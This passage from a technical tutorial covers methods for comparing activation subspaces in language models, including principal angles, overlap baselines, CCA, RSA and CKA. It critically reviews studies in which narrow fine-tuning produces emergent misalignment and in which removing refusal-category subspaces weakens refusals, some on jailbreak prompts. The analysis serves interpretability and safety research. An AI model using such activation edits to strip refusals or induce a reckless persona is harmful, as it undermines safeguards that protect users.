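In this formula, μ is the average training shift and P projects onto the chosen components. With 128 components, the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and actual shifts averaged about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last prompt token. The similarity was higher at layer 32 than at layer 64, the last layer.

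Squaring the cosine gives a lower bound on the share of an evaluation shift x's squared length that lies in the training subspace, which is spanned by μ and the 128 components. The rebuilt shift lies in this subspace, and no vector in the subspace can have a higher cosine with x than x's own projection does. The squared cosine isn't the exact share because the formula adds μ back. On average, the training subspace therefore contains at least 49–81% of an evaluation shift's squared length.

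That is a large share, but it isn't evidence of a single misalignment direction. The match improved steadily as Zhang and colleagues added components, so much of the change was spread over many directions. Some of the match comes from the average shift μ, which the formula would return even with no components. A fair baseline would be to rebuild the shifts from the 128 directions of greatest variance in ordinary activations, or from shifts caused by harmless fine-tuning. A high cosine in either case would mean the subspace mostly describes how fine-tuning changes these models in general.

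Zhang and colleagues did use random directions as a control for a related result. The more an evaluation prompt's original activations lay within the training prompts' subspace, the easier its shift was to rebuild. At the last prompt token in layer 32, a curve fitted to this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in the cosine, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. The 84% figure fell to 26% in layer 64, and to 25% in layer 32 when they averaged activations over all prompt tokens.

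They also used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmless the answers to each evaluation prompt would be afterwards. The predictors were the squared components of each activation along 150 random directions. On held-out prompts, these accounted for 22–52% of the variation in harmlessness scores. Enough random directions can therefore predict which prompts will produce harmful answers, so a direction that does this needn't have any special role in misalignment.

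## Comparing two subspaces with principal angles

The differences between matched prompts often spread over several directions, and a hypothesis about a concept can involve several too. The researcher then compares a hypothesised subspace, such as the two-dimensional truth subspace that Bürger and colleagues proposed, with one derived from the differences Δᵢ in new prompt pairs. Principal angles measure how closely the two subspaces coincide. Both have to come from the same layer of the same model, because angles between directions in unrelated spaces are not meaningful.

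### Calculating the angles

Suppose the hypothesised subspace has k dimensions, the estimated subspace has k′, and each activation has d entries. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace. Make them the columns of two matrices, A for the hypothesised subspace and B for the estimated one.
2. Calculate AᵀB, the table of inner products between the columns of A and the columns of B.
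3. Find the singular values of AᵀB, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. There are as many of them as the smaller of k and k′.
4. Take the arccosine of each one, θᵢ = arccos σᵢ.

The first angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. If Ax and By are unit vectors from the two subspaces, the cosine of the angle between them is xᵀ(AᵀB)y. The largest value of this expression is the largest singular value of AᵀB, which is therefore the cosine of the first angle. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to the ones already used.

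Step 1 is easy to get wrong because probe directions usually aren't perpendicular. Using them directly as columns gives singular values that aren't cosines and can exceed 1. For the estimated subspace, a singular value decomposition of the Δᵢ gives perpendicular unit vectors. But if the researcher first subtracts the average difference from each Δᵢ, the subspace describes only how the pairs vary around that average and may leave out the average difference altogether.

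As an example, take the plane spanned by e₁ = (1, 0, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1, 0), and the plane spanned by e₁ and (0, ½, √3/2). The matrix AᵀB has 1 and ½ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0° and 60°. The subspace overlap is the average squared cosine:

overlap = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / min(k, k′) = (1 + ¼) / 2 = 0.625.

If the estimated subspace is the line along Δ, the overlap is the projection share of Δ in the hypothesised subspace. If it has more dimensions, but no more than the hypothesised subspace, the overlap is the average projection share of the columns of B. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) applies the same algebra to scores across examples, so it can compare different models.

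### Reducing several angles to one number

Some papers report only the smallest angle, as *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) does for the probe subspaces of pairs of concepts. This angle is easy to interpret, but it is 0° whenever the subspaces share a direction, however different they are otherwise. It is uninformative in the example above, because any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line.

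The smallest angle also shrinks as the subspaces gain dimensions. In a 4,096-dimensional space, it is typically about 85° for two random nine-dimensional subspaces and about 72° for two random 100-dimensional ones. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* therefore compares each angle with the fifth percentile for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same dimensions.

The average squared cosine uses all the angles, but different sets of angles can give the same average. For two planes, the average is 0.5 if the angles are 0° and 90°, and also if both angles are 45°. The planes share a direction in the first case but not in the second.

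Listing the angles avoids this ambiguity. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) compares 36-dimensional subspaces associated with blocks added to a language model. In one comparison, about 15 of the 36 angles were below 85° and about five were below 80°, but only about one was below 60°. For random subspaces of that size, all 36 were between 85° and 90°. The average squared cosine for that comparison would be below 0.1, which would not show that a few directions are much closer than the rest.

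"Overlap" can also refer to different formulas. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, which would give 0.75 in the example instead of 0.625. The relative difference is much larger for nearly perpendicular subspaces. Two random four-dimensional subspaces in 5,120 dimensions have an average squared cosine of about 0.0008 and an average cosine of about 0.02. *Keep It CALM* (2026) reports the average angle alongside the average squared cosine, and neither can be calculated from the other.

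#### When one subspace is larger

If two subspaces have different dimensions, an overlap of 1 means only that the larger contains the smaller. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) defines its overlap this way. For example, a single probe direction inside a 50-dimensional difference subspace has an overlap of 1, even though the other 49 dimensions are orthogonal to the probe.

Two fractions distinguish these cases. The sum of squared cosines divided by k is the fraction of the hypothesised subspace that lies inside the estimated one. Divided by k′, it is the fraction of the estimated subspace that the hypothesis covers. In the example, these are 100% and 2%. Researchers need the second fraction to measure how much of a difference a hypothesis accounts for, because the first doesn't fall when the hypothesis misses directions.

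In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) compared subspaces of different sizes while studying how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. Using distributed alignment search, they found eight-dimensional subspaces for months and weekdays and 16-dimensional ones for hours and ordinary addition. The months subspace could therefore lie entirely inside the addition subspace and span only half of its dimensions.

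An intervention gave better evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. Feucht and colleagues copied the component in the two tasks' combined subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months. They expected the model to answer February, the second month, because 14 is two more than 12. Across months, weekdays and hours, these swaps produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time.

#### Weighting directions by variance

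Subspace overlap gives every direction equal weight, even if 95% of the observed variation lies along just one of them. Neuroscientists often use the alignment index instead, which Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, calculated for recordings from two monkeys. Let C be the covariance of the data to be explained, such as the pair differences Δᵢ, and let A again hold perpendicular unit vectors spanning the hypothesised subspace. Then

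alignment index = tr(AᵀCA) / (sum of the k largest eigenvalues of C).

The numerator is the variance inside the hypothesised subspace, and the denominator is the most variance that any k-dimensional subspace could contain.

Suppose the differences have a variance of 9 along e₁, 1 along e₂ and none elsewhere. Two hypothesised planes, one spanned by e₁ and e₃ and the other by e₂ and e₃, each have an overlap of 0.5 with the plane of the differences, but their alignment indices are 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Swapping the two datasets leaves the overlap unchanged but usually changes the index, because the index then uses the other dataset's covariance.

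Weighting directions equally has advantages for some questions. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compared pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Each head in GPT-2 Small reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces. They ranked the pairs by the sum of squared cosines and by an older score that emphasises directions with large weights. The sum of squared cosines better identified the 36 heads linked to a name-completion task, with an average precision–recall score of 0.395 against 0.265. The directions with the largest weights were evidently not always the relevant ones.

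A low value on either measure doesn't mean that two representations are unrelated. In the monkeys' motor cortex, activity while preparing to reach and activity during the reach occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, but a linear map could predict one from the other. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in people chasing prey in a video game. The ten leading directions of the maps for the player's own position explained 70.7% of the variance in those maps, but only 12.4% of the variance in maps for the chased prey's position. Decoders trained on one agent's position still worked on another's.

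### What random subspaces would give

The expected overlap of random subspaces has a simple formula. Hold the hypothesised subspace fixed, with projector P, and draw the other at random, with projector P′. The sum of squared cosines equals tr(PP′). A random subspace is equally likely to point any way, so the average of P′ must treat all directions alike, which makes it a multiple of the identity matrix. Its trace is k′, so the average is (k′/d)I. Then

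average of tr(PP′) = (k′/d) tr P = kk′/d,

and dividing by the smaller dimension gives an expected overlap of max(k, k′)/d.

Two random planes in three dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/3, so the example planes' overlap of 0.625 is slightly below chance. For two random four-dimensional subspaces in a model with 5,120 dimensions, the expected overlap is 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

The overlap of random subspaces also varies very little. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions have an average overlap of 0.083 with a standard deviation of less than 0.002, by Yamagiwa and colleagues' approximation. Real subspaces almost never follow this random distribution. Even the type of weight pairing closest to it had a noticeably different spread, and Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using it for significance tests. Its spread is so narrow that almost any structure common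 to a model's weights or activations will look significant.

As with projection shares, random subspaces drawn according to the data's covariance are a fairer baseline for activations. Elsayed and colleagues drew 10,000 of them for their recordings and found that the preparation and movement subspaces overlapped less than the random ones did.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* adds another baseline, subspaces taken from independently trained models. The models' coordinates have no shared meaning, so any overlap between the subspaces shows how much the estimation procedure produces on its own. Shuffling labels within pairs can't provide a baseline for a subspace fitted to uncentred differences, because it leaves that subspace unchanged.

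One unusually large coordinate can raise the overlap on its own. If two subspaces share a direction, their overlap is at least 1/min(k, k′), or 0.5 for two planes. In Gemma-3, one coordinate held most of the squared length of difference vectors. A coordinate like that could produce a high overlap between unrelated concepts.

### Choosing the rank

The algebra does not determine how many dimensions to give each estimated subspace, and the overlap depends on that choice. Suppose two sets of differences share two strong directions and otherwise contain only noise. With k = k′ = 2, the overlap is near 1. With k = k′ = 4, it falls to about 0.5 because half of each subspace is noise. With k = k′ = d, the overlap is always 1 because both subspaces are the whole space.

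The rank also affects whether the subspace is reproducible. If the variances along three perpendicular axes are 10, 9.8 and 1, a one-dimensional subspace may lie along the first axis in one sample and the second axis in another, giving an overlap of 0. A two-dimensional subspace would include both axes in both samples. Setting the rank at a clear drop in variance therefore gives more stable results than setting it between similar values.

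Researchers can measure this instability by estimating the subspace separately on two halves of the data and calculating the overlap between the two estimates. This self-overlap limits what a comparison with another subspace can show. If two estimates of the same concept overlap by only 0.4, an overlap of 0.35 between different concepts may be nearly as high as the data allow. Researchers should also fix the rank before calculating overlaps, or report results for several ranks.

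### A persona subspace in a model that had not been fine-tuned

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one kind of bad advice makes it harmful on unrelated topics. One explanation is that the model already represents what kind of person is writing, and narrow training changes this representation. If so, the representation should exist before the training and be similar across subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

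The study first generated answers under a neutral system prompt. The model then read each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so the change in their activations must have come from the different prompts.

For each pair of prompts, Nadaf averaged the activations over each answer's tokens and subtracted one average from the other. Twelve pairs at 24 layers gave 288 differences for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. The four leading directions of each domain's differences formed its persona subspace. The 288 differences are far from independent, since they come from only 12 pairs at neighbouring layers.

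The average overlap between domains was 0.513, ranging from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports. Nadaf compares this average with the random expectation of 0.00078 and reports a ratio of 657. The ratio depends heavily on the model's width. In a model half as wide, the same overlap would give a ratio of about 330. If the differences effectively lay in a 100-dimensional space, two random four-dimensional subspaces of it would overlap by 0.04 on average, and the ratio would be 13, which would still be a strong result.

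A more serious problem is that overlap between domains doesn't show which concept the subspaces capture. The persona prompts share a sentence template, which may account for some of the 0.513 overlap. Nadaf also built subspaces for writing style in the same way, from contrasts such as formal and casual or terse and florid. These overlapped more across domains, by 0.801, while subspaces for topic overlapped by 0.455. The high value for style is unsurprising, because formal writing is much the same in medicine and in code.

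#### Testing whether persona is just style

Comparing 0.513 with 0.801 can't settle whether the persona subspace is really a style subspace, so Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional core for persona and another for style, and measured the overlap between the cores. This containment test gave 0.182 for persona and style and 0.097 for persona and topic, both below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance.

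The paper concludes that about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. That is correct as an average over eight dimensions, but the overlap is uneven. The squared cosines sum to 8 × 0.182, or about 1.5, and only one or two of the eight cosines were well above zero. The cores therefore have one or two fairly close pairs of directions and are otherwise nearly perpendicular. If one of the close directions accounted for most of the behaviour, the average of 0.182 would not show it.

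The overlap of 0.182 is also far above the 0.0016 (8/5,120) expected by chance. In the hypothetical 100-dimensional space, however, the expected overlap would be 0.08, so persona and style would be only moderately more similar than chance. Nadaf acknowledges that different prompts for persona or style could have put the boundary elsewhere.

#### Removing and adding the subspace

Geometry can't show whether the model uses the subspace, so Nadaf also intervened on it. These experiments used separate persona subspaces of up to four dimensions at layers 18, 24 and 30, found before any fine-tuning. During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Nadaf removed the component in these subspaces from every activation at the three layers. Nadaf stopped removing it before testing the model, so the results reflect what the model had learned.

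A judge model classified 27.7% of answers to unrelated questions as misaligned without the removal, and 0.0% of 2,100 answers with it. When random subspaces of the same dimensions were removed instead, the rate was 27.5%.

The random control is weaker than it appears. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, while the persona subspace contains much more. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of removing persona information from the effect of removing any heavily used part of the activation. A better control would match the amount removed, as Shao and colleagues did for other subspaces. Nadaf notes that the study lacks such a control. The study also used only one random draw.

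The fine-tuned model also lost the behaviour it was trained to produce. The rate of reckless financial advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although the study required it to change by no more than five percentage points. This could mean that giving reckless financial advice and being broadly misaligned depend on the same representation, or that the removal prevented the model from adopting a bad character at all. The measurement can't distinguish these explanations because it uses the same alignment scores as the main result, so anything that makes all answers look well aligned will also bring the rate of reckless advice to zero.

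The effect depended on when the subspace was removed. Removing it from an already misaligned model during generation eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (interval 17% to 52%), while the matching random control had almost no effect. The subspace may be necessary for learning the behaviour under this training method, but most of the behaviour can evidently continue without it.

Nadaf also added a persona direction to the original model without fine-tuning it. As the added vector grew from 10% to 30% of a typical activation's length, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment over that range. This experiment used only the leading direction at each layer, so it provides no evidence that the other three dimensions matter.

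Disrupting the model's normal assistant character is unlikely to explain why removing the persona subspace reduced misalignment. The persona directions do overlap with a direction for that character, with an average cosine of 0.565. But when Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction before removing it, misalignment still fell to 0.0%.

The study provides good evidence that something in this subspace affects misalignment in one 14B model. The overlap of 0.513 would not have shown this by itself, and it doesn't measure how far fine-tuning moves activations along a persona direction.

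### Why overlap doesn't predict side effects

If two behaviours have overlapping subspaces, changing one might also change the other. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested this on categories of refusal, such as requests for harmful, copyrighted or deceptive material, and on categories of sycophancy, such as agreeing with false claims about history or maths. They compared categories only within each behaviour, so the results don't show whether refusal overlaps with sycophancy.

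For each refusal category, they wrote 100 requests and used 60% of them to find the subspace. Each request appeared twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. For each request, they calculated the difference between the two last-token activations. They then subtracted the average difference and kept the two leading directions. These subspaces therefore describe how the change in activations varies between requests, and may not include the average change.

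They suspected that different categories would look alike just because all the differences involve the same decision to refuse or comply. To correct for this, they pooled the differences from all categories and found the two leading directions most closely correlated with the model's preference for answering "REFUSE" over "COMPLY". They then removed those directions and recalculated the subspaces.

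The paper describes the original overlap as high and attributes it mainly to the shared decision signal. The averages over the last 12 layers support this only for Llama:

| Model | Overlap between categories, original | Overlap between categories, decision signal removed | Overlap within a category, resampled data | Correlation of overlap with side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.43 |
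| Gemma-2-9B | 0.246 | 0.266 | 0.402 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.21 |

In Gemma and Mistral, overlap started much lower and rose slightly when Sharma and colleagues removed the decision signal. This can happen because the next two directions replace the removed ones and may be more alike across categories.

The column for resampled data makes the remaining overlap between categories hard to interpret. For that column, they resampled the prompts at one layer and repeated the whole procedure for the same category, with the decision signal removed. They consider the subspaces stable because the resulting overlaps are hundreds of times the value expected by chance. But in Llama and Mistral, two different categories overlap about as much as two estimates of a single category, so with this amount of data the procedure can barely distinguish one category's subspace from another's.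 The comparison is approximate because the overlap between categories is averaged over 12 layers, while the resampled overlap comes from one.

#### Removing one category and measuring another

To measure side effects, Sharma and colleagues removed one category's subspace from the model's activations and recorded how the preference for refusing changed on new prompts from every category. They measured this preference as the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". Removing a subspace changed it by an average of 3.1 to 5.0 for its own category and 3.0 to 4.7 for the others, so the side effects were more than 90% as large as the intended effect in all three models. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces changed it by at most 0.025, although these controls also weren't matched for the amount of activation removed.

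Overlap predicted the size of the side effects poorly. In Llama, the correlation of 0.43 means overlap accounted for about 18% of the variation in size, and in the other two models it accounted for less than 5%. Each correlation uses 240 data points, but these are the same 20 pairings of categories measured at 12 neighbouring layers, so they provide weaker evidence than 240 independent points would. Among larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern.

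Results from a separate set of jailbreak prompts show that overlap can be a very poor predictor of how removing one category's subspace affects another category. In Gemma-2-9B, the subspace for sexual content had an overlap of at most 0.10 with each of the other seven categories. Removing it reduced the preference for refusing by 3.7 to 4.0 in all seven, almost as much as the 4.2 for sexual content itself. The categories "illegal goods" and "illegal" had an overlap of 0.68, the highest in that model. Removing the "illegal goods" subspace changed the preference for refusing by only −0.14 in the "illegal" category, and removing the "illegal" subspace changed it by +0.94 in the "illegal goods" category.

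This last pair also shows that overlap alone can't be enough, because overlap is symmetric and the effects of the interventions are not.

A first-order approximation explains the failure. Let P project onto the subspace being removed, let h be an activation from the target category, and let g be the gradient of the refusal measure with respect to that activation. Removing the subspace changes the measure by approximately

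−g · Ph.

The target category's own subspace doesn't appear in this formula. The effect depends on how much of the target's activation lies in the removed subspace and how sensitive the output is to that part. Removing a subspace that carries the general decision to refuse can therefore affect every category, even those whose subspaces are perpendicular to it.

Sharma and colleagues give a similar explanation. They find that large side effects occur mainly when two categories overlap and the removed subspace is at a small angle to the decision directions. This pattern was clearest in Llama and Gemma. It isn't firmly established, since they also report several cases in the larger models where larger angles went with stronger side effects.

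Their method may understate how well overlap predicts side effects. They measured overlap after removing the decision signal, but the interventions removed the original subspaces, which still contained that signal. When they removed four decision directions instead of one before measuring overlap, the correlation with side effects fell from 0.54 to 0.02 in Llama and from 0.23 to −0.04 in Mistral. Much of the predictive value in those two models may therefore have come from the decision signal.

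The number of dimensions removed also mattered. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, removing a one-dimensional subspace changed the refusal measure for the target category by 2.1 and for the other categories by 1.2. Removing two dimensions changed them by 4.3 and 3.8. Removing three increased the side effect on the other categories to 5.1 but left the intended effect almost unchanged at 4.2.

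## CCA, RSA and CKA: comparing whole representations

Principal angles can't compare two different models directly, because the models don't share an activation space. The seventh entry of a Llama activation has no counterpart in Qwen, and the two activations may have different numbers of entries. The problem is milder between layers of a single model or stages of its training, but a coordinate's meaning can still change from one to the next.

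Researchers can, however, run the same n prompts through both models and compare how the activations vary from prompt to prompt. X is the table of activations from one model, with a row for each prompt and a column for each coordinate, and Y is the corresponding table for the other model. We first subtract each column's mean so that every column averages zero.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) are the usual methods for comparing whole representations. They give a score for the whole representation, and an activation difference Δ may have little influence on that score. None of them directly returns the share of Δ that lies along a probe direction. But in CCA and CKA, the second matrix being compared, Y, doesn't have to come from a model. If Y is a single column of condition labels, we can write both scores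 in terms of Δ and see what each one leaves out.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Scoring n prompts along a direction w gives a vector Xw with one entry per prompt. The score vectors for all directions in a model form a subspace of the n-dimensional space whose axes are the prompts. The two models therefore give two subspaces of the same space, and CCA calculates the principal angles between them. The cosines of these angles are the canonical correlations, ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ ….

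Because each column has mean zero, the cosine between two score vectors is their correlation. The first canonical correlation is therefore the highest correlation between scores along any direction in one model and scores along any direction in the other. Papers usually report the average of the canonical correlations or of their squares. The average of the squares is the subspace overlap from the previous section, calculated in the space of prompts.

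#### CCA with one binary label

Let Y be a column of labels, +1 for test prompts and −1 for deployment prompts, with equally many of each. There is then only one canonical correlation. The covariance between the activations and the label is Δ/2, so the squared correlation between the label and the scores along w is

(w·Δ)² / (4 wᵀCw),

where C is the covariance of all the activations pooled. The direction w ∝ C⁻¹Δ maximises this. It is also the direction of Σ⁻¹Δ, because C differs from the within-condition covariance Σ only by a multiple of ΔΔᵀ. With a binary label, CCA is therefore Fisher's discriminant, and its score is

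ρ² = D² / (4 + D²), where D² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

This ignores how large the difference is. In the invented model, the layout and test coordinates move by 10 and 1. If their standard deviations within each condition are 1 and 0.1, either coordinate alone gives D² = 100 and ρ = 0.98, although layout accounts for 99% of the squared length of Δ. CCA whitens both sets of activations before comparing them, which removes all information about scale, as the formula in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) shows.

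#### Too few examples

With n examples, score vectors that average zero occupy only n − 1 dimensions. If the activations have at least n − 1 independent coordinates, some direction will therefore match any given set of labels perfectly, and CCA will return 1 even for random labels. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that a measure unchanged by invertible linear maps of the activations can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples.

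For activations with 4,096 entries, this rules out plain CCA with 4,097 prompts or fewer. Adding prompts helps slowly, because the expected ρ² for a randomly shuffled label is d/(n − 1), which is still about 0.41 with 10,000 prompts.

#### SVCCA and PWCCA

One fix is to discard dimensions before applying CCA. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) keeps only the top principal components that together explain 99% of each layer's variance, applies CCA to those and averages the correlations. This assumes that low-variance directions are mostly noise. In an image classifier, the top 25 directions from this procedure gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of the layer.

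Discarding low-variance directions is risky when the aim is to find a particular concept. The truth probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on arithmetic captured only 0.5–1.0% of the total variance, so keeping only the top directions that explain 99% of the variance could remove most of a signal that size.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed, keeps all the correlations but weights them. Let hᵢ be the score vector of the ith canonical direction, scaled to length one, and zⱼ the jth column of X. The weight of ρᵢ is proportional to

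αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·zⱼ|,

so directions that account for more of the activations count for more. The motivation came from training runs in which many canonical correlations kept changing after performance had settled, which suggested that they reflected noise. In simulations with a known shared signal, adding noise dimensions dragged the plain average down but had little effect on the weighted one.

With a binary label, however, there is only one correlation, so its weight is always 1 and PWCCA gives the same score as plain CCA. It therefore adds no information about the length of Δ.

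### Representational similarity analysis

RSA calculates the distance between every pair of activations within one model, does the same in the other model, and compares the two lists of distances. It doesn't match directions. Neuroscientists introduced it in 2008 to compare kinds of brain recording that have no common units. The activations can come from single prompts or be averages over conditions, and n activations give n(n − 1)/2 distances. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, treats RSA as a family of measures that differ in how they compare activations within a model and how they compare the resulting lists. The usual choice for comparing the lists is Spearman's rank correlation.

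One of the lists can also come from a hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis matrix for test awareness has a 0 for each pair of conditions with the same framing (test or deployment) and a 1 for each pair with different framings.

#### A two-by-two example

Take the four average activations of the crossed design, and suppose framing moves the activation by 1 and format moves it by 3 along a perpendicular axis. The four averages form a rectangle, and its six pairs of corners have these squared distances:

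| What differs between the two conditions | Pairs | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Framing only | 2 | 1 |
| Format only | 2 | 9 |
| Both | 2 | 10 |

Let F be the hypothesis matrix for framing and M the one for format. A regression with both matrices fits the squared distances exactly:

squared distance = 1 × F + 9 × M.

Framing therefore accounts for 1 of the 10 units between benchmark tests and casual deployment prompts. This equals the projection share of that difference along the framing direction, so it is the closest RSA result to an answer to the original question. The ratio of 1 to 9 has no units, so one can compare it between models whose activations have different lengths and numbers of entries.

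The regression should include a constant. If each average comes from m prompts, sampling noise adds about 2 tr Σ/m to every squared distance. With tr Σ = 500 and m = 100, the squared distances become 11, 19 and 20, and the constant absorbs the extra 10.

The axes also have to be perpendicular for the split to be a projection share. If framing and format meet at 60°, the two diagonals have squared lengths of 13 and 7, and this inequality shows that the axes aren't perpendicular. The squared lengths still average 10, so the regression again gives 1 and 9. But the framing direction now has a projection share of 48% in the longer diagonal, because much of the format effect lies along it too.

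#### What ranks and cosines lose

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances, which would be the same whether format moved activations by 1.1 or by 300. In this example, it is 0.87 for the format matrix and exactly 0 for the framing matrix. A researcher who tested framing alone would conclude that it had no effect on the geometry, although it moves the activation in both formats.

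Keeping the squared distances helps only if both matrices go into the same regression. Tested separately, the framing matrix has an ordinary correlation of −0.41 with the squared distances, because the pairs that differ only in framing are the closest together.

Cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activations, causes a different problem because it depends on where zero is. Suppose every activation also contains a shared component of 10 along the format axis. Moving along that axis then changes an activation's length but barely changes its angle. The cosine distances are 0.005 and 0.003 for the pairs that differ in framing, and 0 and 0.0003 for the pairs that differ in format. Framing now appears to matter far more than format, although neither effect has changed.

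The way distance is measured in RSA can alter published conclusions. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used RSA to compare 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. Switching between two conventions for measuring distance barely changed the ranking of the representations (rank correlation 0.93) but changed the ranking of the languages much more (0.43).

### Centred kernel alignment

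CKA compares tables of inner products between examples instead of distances. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes it as closely related to RSA for that reason, and the two become equivalent when RSA centres its tables, according to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025). Linear CKA, the most common version, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

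The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

#### CKA with one binary label

Let Y be the column y of balanced ±1 labels again. Multiplying it by the activations adds up those from the test prompts and subtracts those from the deployment prompts:

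yᵀX = (n/2)Δᵀ.

The squared length of this is n²‖Δ‖²/4, and yᵀy = n. Substituting both gives

CKA = n‖Δ‖² / (4‖XᵀX‖_F).

Unlike CCA, this does depend on the length of Δ. To compare it with the variance share, replace XᵀX with nC, where C is the pooled covariance. The score becomes ‖Δ‖²/(4‖C‖_F), while the gap between the conditions contributes a share of ‖Δ‖²/(4 tr C) to the total variance. The numerators are identical, and the ratio of the two is the square root of the participation ratio:

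CKA = (share of total variance due to the condition) × √(participation ratio).

The second factor can change CKA greatly even when the activation difference, its share of the variance and the accuracy of the best probe stay the same. In the earlier example, the condition accounted for 1.2% of the total variance, and 499 of the 506.25 units of variance were perpendicular to Δ. If those 499 units are spread evenly over 499 directions, CKA is 0.27. If they all lie along one direction, it is 0.013.

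If the direction u = Δ/‖Δ‖ is removed from every activation, CKA between the original and edited activations stays close to 1. The score is 0.95 when variance is evenly spread and 0.9999 when it is concentrated, even though the edited activations no longer differ between the conditions on average. A high CKA after an edit is therefore poor evidence that the edit left a concept intact.

#### Dominant directions

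Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA is a weighted version of CCA. Both add up the squared cosines between the principal score vectors of the two models, but CKA multiplies each one by the variances its two vectors account for. Rotating the activations or rescaling them all equally therefore leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single direction changes it.

Suppose two models have 100 independent dimensions each and share only one, which has a variance of 100. The other 99 have a variance of 1 and are unrelated between the models. Their CKA is 0.99, while the average squared canonical correlation is 0.01. In some language models, one or two directions hold at least half of the variance, so a near-perfect CKA between two such models may reflect very little shared structure.

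Weighting by variance has good empirical support. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was the corresponding layer.

| Measure | Changes that never alter the score | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (average squared correlation) | Any invertible linear map | 10.6% |
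| SVCCA (average squared correlation) | Linear maps that preserve the retained subspace | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | Equal rescaling of all coordinates | 11.1% |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and equal rescaling | 99.3% |

CKA had this advantage only on those networks. On Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, every measure did better than chance, and the average squared canonical correlation was among the best.

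### Scores that rise by chance

Unrelated representations don't score zero on these measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proved that for two independent representations with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the squared covariances in CKA's numerator add up to d_x d_y/(n − 1) on average, where d_x and d_y are the numbers of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. If both representations have d dimensions, their CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wider models appear more alike.

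The formula above implies that shuffling balanced binary labels gives an average CKA of √(participation ratio)/(n − 1). With 200 prompts and a sample participation ratio of 100, this baseline is 0.05, about four times the 0.013 that a real difference produced in the concentrated example.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises scores further, just as choosing the best layer raises a probe's score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs.

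Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by permutation:

1. Shuffle the rows of Y so that they no longer match the prompts in X, and recalculate the score. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
2. Pool the 200 shuffled scores with the real one and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%.
3. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

A raw CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20 after correction. If the reported number is a maximum over layers, each shuffle has to use the same new order for every layer, and the researcher has to take the maximum over layers for each shuffle before setting the threshold. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest value still inflates the result.

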